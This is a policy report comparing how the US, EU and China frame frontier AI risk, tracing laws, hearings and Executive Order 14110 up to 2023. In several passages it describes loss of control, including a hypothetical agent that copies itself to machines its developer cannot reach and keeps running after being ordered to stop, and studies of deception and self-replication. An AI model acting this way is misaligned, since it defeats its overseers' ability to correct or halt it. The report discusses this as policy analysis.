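# Existential risk from frontier AI as a US policy framing, compared with the priorities of Europe, China and other governments

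## Terms and how to read a government's priorities

Most large governments now have some policy on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, but they prioritize different dangers. According to a common description, the United States stresses existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, Europe stresses fundamental rights, and China stresses social stability. This report tests that description against speeches, laws, institutions and negotiations from before 2023 to December 2026.

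Published comparisons disagree about governments' AI priorities. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* gives Europe and China their usual priorities but lists the market, not extinction, as the American one. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* comes close to reversing the common claim, arguing that the US rejects an emerging consensus on AI safety that the EU and China support. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that EU rules are mostly about managing risk and keeping society stable, and use rights as rhetoric. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are starting to agree about the worst dangers. Some of this disagreement is real, and some comes from people using the same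 words for different things.

### The models and the risks

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, such as writing text and code, while a narrow model is limited to a task such as playing chess or ranking search results. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it, and this kind of change makes the term hard to write into law. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) acknowledges that critics also find the definition unclear and consider the word itself a kind of hype.

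Lawmakers often rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it can be counted. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to reach 10^26. Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and probably a worsening one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains came increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while the model is answering. A count of training operations does not include the computation used to answer.

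Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage short of extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed five million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a pandemic with no survivors or a world permanently run by AI systems in which people survive but have no say. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the catastrophic level at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Keeping the two separate is more useful for understanding governments' priorities, because a legislator can vote for a law against engineered pandemics without holding any view about extinction. Several US states have laws that define catastrophic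 risk with numerical thresholds.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings. The one with legal force comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, where it means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A model that let an amateur shut down hospitals in several countries would be an example. The Code of Practice that guides developers under the Act names four such risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as falling demand for junior writers, and include a note warning readers of the difference.

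Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto machines its developer cannot reach and keep working after the developer orders it to stop. How bad this is depends on how much harm follows and how long it lasts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from earlier work that runs from "deviation" (little harm, easy to end) through "bounded" loss of control (severe harm that people can still end) to "strict" loss of control (severe and hard to end). Even a permanent loss of control might not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) mentions the complete marginalization of humanity as another possible outcome, which would still be existential under the definition above. People can also lose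 control passively, without an AI seizing it, by handing over so many decisions that nobody can oversee them any longer.

Two competent ministries could read the same evidence on loss of control and rank the danger quite differently. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of AI properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, and called the overall case "weakly plausible". They were grading the experiments, most of which used artificial settings, not estimating a probability. The studies only cover models up to mid-2025, which are now old.

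Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work, for example a single system that outperforms the best physicists, programmers and military planners at their own jobs. Artificial general intelligence, as usually defined, only has to match people. Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so readers can no longer infer from the word in an American document that its author expects such a system.

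### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it also covers national security and the policing of political content. In English, Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, and secure if it can withstand technical interference. For example, it is a safety problem if a model teaches a novice to make poison, and a security problem if a company lets thieves copy its model. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that some analysts write "safety/security" when the context does not show which is meant.

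Context sometimes settles what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. They put the call in a passage on public security, after food safety, drug safety and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that they had in mind large-scale threats to the public, something like an industrial disaster. A Chinese standard for generative AI, however, requires developers to guard against 31 *anquan* risks. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity, come first. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated an earlier version of the standard, points out that the list also includes algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data.

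Analysts draw opposite conclusions from this material. Sheehan sees Chinese policy taking up the extreme risks that worry Western researchers, while the China Media Project warns that some of the apparent convergence is imaginary. They rely on different documents, and both could be right about the ones they use. Comparing countries by how often "AI safety" appears in English translations does not work.

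### What a framing selects

A framing is a description of a problem that also settles, often without argument, what sort of problem it is. Entman's classic essay *Framing* (2015, first published in 1993) describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. He cites an experiment in which 72 percent of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease, while 22 percent chose the same programme when it was described as one under which 400 people would die. He also cites a survey on AIDS policy, in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question was about civil rights, and a majority supported compulsory testing when it was about public health.

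A frame's omissions also matter. According to Entman, US news coverage before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions followed by war. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so supporters of that option had little chance of influencing anyone.

A regulator's framing has to specify more than a journalist's, because somebody must carry out the remedy. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the decisions that any risk regulator makes, including who is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, and which institutions and resources to assign to each risk category. For AI, a framing consists of five choices: which harm counts, who must act, what triggers a duty, which agency leads, and which forum governments negotiate in.

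Officials can agree on every step by which an AI model could cause harm and still make very different choices about the danger. For a model that helps someone make a pathogen, Chin describes the steps as a chain in which the model has the capability, someone releases the pathogen, and many people are hurt or die. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

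| Framing | Harm that counts | Who must act | What triggers a duty | Lead agency | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security threat | An attack by terrorists or a hostile state | The government, with the developer guarding access | Tests that show real help to a weapon-maker | Defence, intelligence or homeland security | Closed briefings, export controls, arms-control talks |
| Product defect | A dangerous answer from a product on sale | The developer | Putting the model on the market | A product-safety regulator | Standards bodies, trade talks |
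| Rights issue | Lives lost, and also users whom the safeguards spy on or shut out | The developer, and any state body that screens users | An effect on a protected right | Courts and data-protection authorities | Human-rights bodies and treaties |
| Threat to public order | Disease, panic and the spread of forbidden knowledge | The service provider, under state supervision | Opening the service to the public | The internet regulator, police and emergency services | Mostly domestic; abroad, talks that stress sovereignty |

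The rows are simplified, but each has real counterparts. President Biden's executive order on AI took the security view of biological weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes the order as considering how much help a model adds beyond what the internet already offers, and weighing that against the model's value for defence. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that the security view quietly moves the decision about who may use a frontier model out of open politics. The EU's procedure for "high-risk" AI systems illustrates the product view. As Fry describes it, the developer has the system assessed, enters it in a database, signs a declaration of conformity and only then sells it, and the authorities keep monitoring it afterwards. The risks that the developer must look for include risks to fundamental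 rights, so the same statute also reflects the rights view.

Assigning each government a single view would therefore be a mistake. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses a risk framework from bodies under China's internet regulator. The framework's drafters worry that terrorists could learn about weapons from AI systems, which closely matches the security view. One of their remedies is to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of the training data, which would also fit a system of content control.

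### Four kinds of evidence

To find out which framing a government acts on, one can look at what its leaders say, what its laws require, what it funds and staffs, and what it seeks in negotiations. These often suggest different framings.

China's AI guidance and its binding law reflect different priorities. The nonbinding framework that Sheehan and Singer describe covers nearly thirty risks, including CBRN weapons and loss of control, while China's binding AI rules have come mainly from the wish to control politically sensitive content. Beijing's priorities therefore look close to those of Western safety researchers in the framework but not in the regulations. Timing explains part of this difference. Only four months after the first version of the framework, the same standards body published a draft plan for the technical standards to implement it, so a nonbinding text may be an early sign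 of law to come.

Governments also state priorities that they lack the staff to pursue. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, finds that where national strategies mention safety at all, the language probably exceeds what the institutions can carry out. Staffing can also distinguish governments whose speeches sound alike. According to Uuk and colleagues, South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart works mainly on CBRN and cyber risks.

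Negotiation may be the easiest evidence to misread, because governments negotiate for more than one reason. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI from a summit in Britain. Sheehan points out that signing placed no new requirements on anyone, and that Chinese officials had long worried about being shut out of international rule-making. The signature is good evidence that Beijing wanted to take part in making the rules, but much weaker evidence that it feared the risks the declaration described.

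Laws and staffing usually deserve more weight than speeches because they require money and political effort. But they change slowly, and a legislature may have passed a law for reasons its current leaders no longer share. A speech can be the first sign of a change in priorities, though sometimes no change follows.

### Who speaks for the United States

"The American position" can mean the position of any of several actors, including the White House, Congress and the states. The White House directs federal agencies, conducts diplomacy and issues executive orders, which a later president can revoke. Congress passes statutes, controls federal money and can override state law, a power known as preemption. States can also pass laws that bind developers, and some have. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) contrasts voluntary cooperation at the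 federal level, under an administration that puts innovation first, with binding laws on frontier models in California and New York.

Companies are the fourth actor, and they are unusually vocal in the US. Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, whereas in China academics have more of a voice and business leaders less. Companies lobby, and they publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. What they tell lawmakers can change quickly. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

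Even in public debate, there is no single American position. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos from the United States, chosen to represent rival schools of thought rather than countries. One warns of extinction, another calls for AI development to go as fast as possible, and the third puts present harms such as surveillance and discrimination first.

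## Before 2023: where each government started

Before 2023, policymakers in Washington, Brussels and Beijing based AI policy on concerns other than human extinction. American officials worried about losing a technological contest with China and, in separate documents, about biased software. The European Commission proposed a product-safety law that would also protect fundamental rights. China had an industrial plan and later issued rules on how algorithms could influence public opinion. Nearly all of this work began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of it concerned systems built for a single task.

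### The United States: China abroad, civil rights at home

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defence. *The Final Report*, published in March 2021, has sixteen chapters, half on defending the country and half on winning the technology competition. In most of them, the danger is that somebody else gets ahead. The commissioners wanted the foundations for using AI across the Defense Department in place by 2025 and American microelectronics to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. In the chapter on China, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

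The commissioners wrote about dangerous AI mostly in connection with weapons. In one chapter, they asked the United States to work with competitors as well as allies to reduce the strategic risks of autonomous weapons. They recommended a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and wanted similar commitments from Russia and China. A nuclear war started by a machine could be an existential catastrophe, so this is probably the closest the commission came to addressing existential risk from AI. But the recommendation dealt with military command and included no requirements for the companies building AI models.

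The commissioners had also noticed that language models were improving quickly. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter that introduces the technology, says few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose, and cites the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The chapter uses this as an example of how hard AI is to forecast. It also describes AI systems to date as narrow.

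In October 2022 the White House published a document with very different concerns. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* starts from harms that had already happened, such as hiring and credit algorithms that discriminated and patient-care systems that proved unsafe or biased. It sets out five principles:

- People should have safe and effective systems.
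- Algorithms should not discriminate against them.
- They should have control over their data.
- They should know when an automated system is being used and why it reached its result.
- They should be able to reach a human being instead, where appropriate.

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, regardless of how advanced the system is. A crude formula that screens tenants would qualify as easily as a neural network, on the reasoning that simple tools can do the same harm. Later rules that rely on training compute take nearly the opposite approach.

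The Blueprint is weak evidence of what the government was prepared to do. A legal notice, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document*, says the Blueprint is non-binding and is not US government policy. It adds that the principles do not limit lawful activities in law enforcement, national security or intelligence, and do not determine the American position in any international negotiation. So the White House could promote the Blueprint at home while its defence policy followed the commission's priorities, without formal contradiction.

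The third American document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023 after about eighteen months of consultation, workshops and drafts. The framework is a voluntary method that any organisation can use. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that buys a loan-scoring model, for instance, would put someone in charge of it, work out whom it could hurt, test its errors across different groups of applicants, and decide whether to fix the model or drop it. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, subject to whatever laws and professional rules already applied.

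One sentence in the NIST framework mentions catastrophe. It advises organisations to cease development and deployment safely where severe harms are already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Taken literally, this is drastic, since a developer would have to stop building a model before anyone had used it. But NIST gave no threshold for "catastrophic", and developers could ignore the advice without penalty. The sentence shows that the idea was acceptable in a federal document by January 2023, but it is much weaker evidence that anybody in government had made catastrophe a priority.

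### The European Union: a law about uses

The EU began with voluntary ethics guidelines. In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts, who published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and non-discrimination. More than 350 organisations later tested a checklist based on them.

Two years later, in April 2021, the European Commission turned much of this into a legislative proposal, the AI Act. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* traces the duties on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy back to the guidelines, and lists the rights at stake, from human dignity to a fair trial. Yet the main legal basis was the EU's power to keep its internal market working, and the Commission worried that member states would split that market by each writing their own AI rules.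 This is weak support for the argument in *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that rights are mostly rhetoric in EU rules, because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights and routinely uses market law to pursue other aims.

The proposal sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission proposed to ban these uses. Social scoring by governments is an example.
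- **High risk.** Companies could sell these systems only after meeting detailed requirements and passing the assessment described in the previous section. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, gives the scoring of exams as one example, since a wrong score can shut someone out of a course or profession.
- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty was openness. People talking to a chatbot, according to a Commission announcement republished by the business chamber EACCNY, should know that they are dealing with a machine.
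- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters are in this tier, along with the great majority of AI systems, and the proposal left them alone.

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission classified systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, a test it took from product-safety law. The test works well for exam-scoring software, whose maker knows what it is for, but a large language model has no single purpose. The same model can mark essays, write spam and answer questions about viruses, and its developer may not know which a customer wants. Under the proposal, a company that turned such a model into an exam marker would probably have had to meet all the high-risk duties, including documenting training data it had never seen, while the model's developer might have had almost no duties. A chatbot capable of helping someone plan a biological attack would have had to disclose that it was a machine, but the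 proposal had no further tier for that capability.

The Commission could have extended the high-risk list later, but only within areas the law already named. It had also chosen the listed systems because their risks had "already materialised" or were likely to soon. That criterion makes sense for a regulator that wants evidence before it imposes costs, but it excludes almost any argument about extinction, which has to concern something that has not happened. The Commission also rejected mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk, which would have covered general-purpose models by default. Most respondents to its consultation preferred a risk-based law, and the Commission wanted to keep compliance costs down.

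Classifying AI by use was difficult even for ordinary business software. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe could not determine, for 40 percent of the systems, whether they were high-risk. The Commission expected each member state to need only one to 25 full-time staff to supervise the law, which might be enough to check paperwork and investigate complaints but not to test the most capable models.

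The Commission had called its approach "future-proof". By December 2022, member states' ministers had agreed on a version that added provisions for general-purpose AI, and the final Act sets separate requirements for general-purpose models.

### China: development first, then public opinion

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It is mainly an industrial strategy, under which China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The planners acknowledged dangers to jobs, privacy and social stability, and called for laws, ethical norms and safety assessment. They also saw AI as a way to maintain stability, for example by detecting changes in the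 public mood early. The plan therefore already included both priorities usually attributed to China, development and stability, but its targets and dates were for development.

Binding rules on algorithms came later and had a narrower focus. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover systems that choose the next video in an app, rank search results or assign orders to delivery drivers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, summarise them as requiring companies to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and forbidding the manipulation of opinion. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for synthetic media such as deepfakes, followed in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real names and label AI-generated content.

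The heaviest duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase from a 2018 rule on internet services. It covers forums, chat groups, short-video and live-streaming platforms, and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to act together. It does not cover, for example, software that spots faulty parts in a factory.

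The provider of a qualifying service must file its algorithm through an online government system within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, what the provider uses it for and a self-assessment report. If the filing is complete, the regulator issues a number that the provider must display to users. The provider must also carry out a security assessment, including of how it would stop illegal content from spreading. The regulator published its first list of filed algorithms in August 2022, with thirty entries from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

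Levy and Perl conclude that risk in the Chinese system depends mainly on the power to shape political discourse, not on harm to individual rights. This seems right about what triggers the rules, but it fits the duties they impose less well. The 2022 rules also protect individuals, mostly in ways familiar from European consumer law. They let users switch off personalised recommendations, forbid platforms from using algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably more than others, and require platforms to protect delivery drivers' pay and rest.

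### The three starting points compared

| Policy | Harm that counted | Who had to act | What triggered action |
|---|---|---|---|
| US competition strategy | Military and economic defeat by China | The federal government | Progress by rivals |
| US civil-rights principles | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unsafe automated decisions | Developers and users of the system, voluntarily | A possible effect on rights, opportunities or services |
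| US risk-management framework | Any harm to people, organisations or the environment | Any organisation that adopted it | A level of risk that the organisation found unacceptable |
| EU proposal | Injury and violations of fundamental rights | Mainly the company selling the system | The system's intended purpose |
| Chinese algorithm rules | Disorder and illegal content, and unfair treatment of users and workers | The company running the service | For filing and assessment, influence over public opinion |

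The European and Chinese triggers for regulation could lead to opposite results for the same product. An app that recommends short videos would usually have been minimal-risk under the EU proposal, but in China it had to go through filing and assessment. Exam-scoring software was high-risk under the EU proposal but would probably not have required filing in China if only schools used it.

A model's capability did not trigger any of these requirements. Suppose a company in 2022 had trained a model that could design a pandemic virus and kept it on its own servers. It would have had no obligations under the EU proposal until it put the model on the market or into use, and none under the Chinese rules until it launched a service. In the United States, NIST's draft was voluntary.

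### Who was discussing long-term risk

Arguments that AI could cause human extinction predate 2022. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and some researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on how to keep very capable systems under human control. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent put a five percent chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. Surveys like this have a self-selection problem, and few respondents had studied the question, but the concern extended well beyond a few philosophers.

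Before 2023, governments had heard the argument that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, but they mostly set it aside. In 2016 a White House committee under President Obama considered superintelligent AI and concluded that long-term concerns about it should have little impact on current policy. The EU's ethics guidelines briefly discussed long-term concerns and noted that many people considered them unrealistic. In China, a 2019 statement of principles from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence, and a 2021 ethics code from a government expert committee asked that AI always remain under human control. Neither text was binding. Britain went a little further in its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, which said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system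 whose goals conflict with human ones.

The United States passed one law on extinction before 2023, though it was not an AI law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress attached to the defence bill of December 2022, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks, including those from pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies. It imposed no new duties on AI developers.

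## 2023–2024: extinction risk enters US federal policy

At the start of 2023, no federal rule treated a capable AI model as dangerous in itself. Over the following months, campaigners, researchers and AI companies argued publicly that AI could cause human extinction. In October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about models that might help people make weapons, attack computer networks or evade human control. The order never used the word "extinction", and most of its provisions dealt with other matters, such as discrimination in hiring and recruitment for federal agencies.

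### Open letters and a Senate hearing

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

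The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs before asking whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also made more ordinary policy requests, including a dedicated regulator, watermarks on AI-generated content, audits, liability for harm and government tracking of large pools of computing power. No laboratory adopted the pause it called for, and Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. However, President Biden's October 2023 executive order included both the tracking of computing power and the labelling of AI content.

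On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as its main witness. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records some of the senators' fears. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and voice-cloning fraud, and called mass unemployment "perhaps the biggest nightmare". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

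Altman proposed that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability, according to the rush transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. During questioning, he suggested testing, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, argued for regulating specific uses rather than the technology itself, which was close to the European Commission's approach in 2021. Senators from both parties liked the idea of a new federal AI agency, but Congress never created one. The law firm Pillsbury names Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's supporters.

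One exchange shows how unfamiliar the extinction argument still was. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a less ambiguous statement, one sentence long. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities, but no leader of Meta signed.

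The statement's brevity helped to attract signatures, since people who disagreed about timing, causes and remedies could all accept a single sentence. The signatures show that hundreds of experts thought the risk deserved serious attention, but not that they agreed on how likely it was or on any particular law.

### From extinction to dangerous capabilities

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that governments should regulate models with certain dangerous capabilities before those capabilities hurt anyone. This proposal was more workable than a rule against extinction, which regulators could not easily enforce because they could not act after a violation. Twenty-four researchers wrote the paper, including several from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft and others from universities and think tanks.

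The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gave three reasons why frontier models need special treatment. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Copies can also spread quickly, through theft or open release, to people who will remove the safeguards. The paper proposed safety standards, reporting requirements that would let regulators see what companies were building, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

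Under their proposal, test results would determine what a company could do with a model. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that could help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them might go on sale with strong safeguards. If an assistant could design a new pathogen and order its manufacture without help, the developer should keep the assistant off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

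Anderljung and colleagues did not think any broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and they called their own definition too imprecise for a law. They suggested it could be made precise with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. They also pointed out that better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models.

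On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test future models inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and research bias and privacy. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, bias and discrimination, and whether a model could copy itself, the danger Altman had described to the Senate in May.

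These promises mostly covered models more powerful than any then on the market, and the White House set no penalties for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can in principle punish a company for deceiving consumers with a false public promise, but that power falls well short of safety regulation. Still, the commitments gave federal officials a list of frontier risks that the main developers had already acknowledged.

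### The Senate's Insight Forums

Congress moved more slowly. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. Musk, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attended the first. Extinction was a small part of the Senate's agenda. Later forums covered innovation, jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, and one of the last two dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios".

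Critics of the guest list complained that senators were relying heavily on executives who stood to profit from AI (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap. Its main proposal was at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI innovation. The roadmap left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

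### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, while the forums were still under way. The text, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), creates a legal category called the "dual-use foundation model". A model belongs in it if it has all of the following features:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally without labelling every example by hand.
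- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks, and they look very much like the examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*:

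| Matter | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Letting a non-expert design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons | Making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Unprecedented offensive abilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws |
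| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive messages tailored to individuals | Absent from the definition |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations, as an example | 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department set its own criteria |

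The order's wording on human control is too close to the paper's to be a coincidence, so either the drafters used the paper or both documents drew on the same earlier text. Either way, researchers' concern about loss of control reached a presidential order almost unchanged, as one of three examples in a definition about national security. The drafters left out disinformation, perhaps because a federal definition of dangerous speech would have raised First Amendment problems.

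A model stays in the category even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse. This makes sense if officials are worried about theft, since someone who steals the model can usually remove them.

Deciding whether an untested model meets this definition is difficult, so the order used training compute as a temporary trigger. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Biological models can be small and still help someone design a pathogen. The ten thousand chips from the earlier example would take about four months to reach 10^26 operations, but less than three hours to pass 10^23. Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow models like these and wanted separate rules for them.

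The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, had very fast internal connections and was theoretically capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster could train a model requiring 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Officials would therefore have known where a very large model could be trained before a company announced one.

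Biden imposed these duties without a new statute by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until NIST wrote testing guidelines, they had to submit the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run these tests or obtain a licence, and it did not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Even so, some Republicans argued that Biden was stretching a Korean War supply law far beyond its purpose.

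As far as outsiders could estimate, no model had reached the reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations when Biden signed the executive order. GPT-4 had probably used about a fifth of that. The reporting rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

### How much of the order was about catastrophe

The order had eight guiding principles. The first was safety and security, but four others were about workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Biden promised workers a "seat at the table", including through collective bargaining, and opposed AI that worsened their jobs or subjected them to undue surveillance. The passage on civil rights named hiring, housing and health care, and cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from the year before. Officials kept the older civil-rights agenda when they added frontier risk.

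*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements for federal bodies in the order. Of these, 23 (15 percent) dealt with safety standards, infrastructure and cybersecurity, or CBRN threats, and 21 were about hiring people with AI skills into government. By this count, the order was not mainly about extinction risk, and some of the 23 requirements had nothing to do with the most capable models.

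The sections rank somewhat differently by deadlines. In the safety section, 90 percent of requirements had a fixed date, compared with 64 percent for civil rights and 50 percent each for workers and privacy. Stanford HAI's earlier research had found that agencies verifiably complete tasks with deadlines more often than tasks without them. However, some civil-rights work is continuous enforcement, which has no natural end date.

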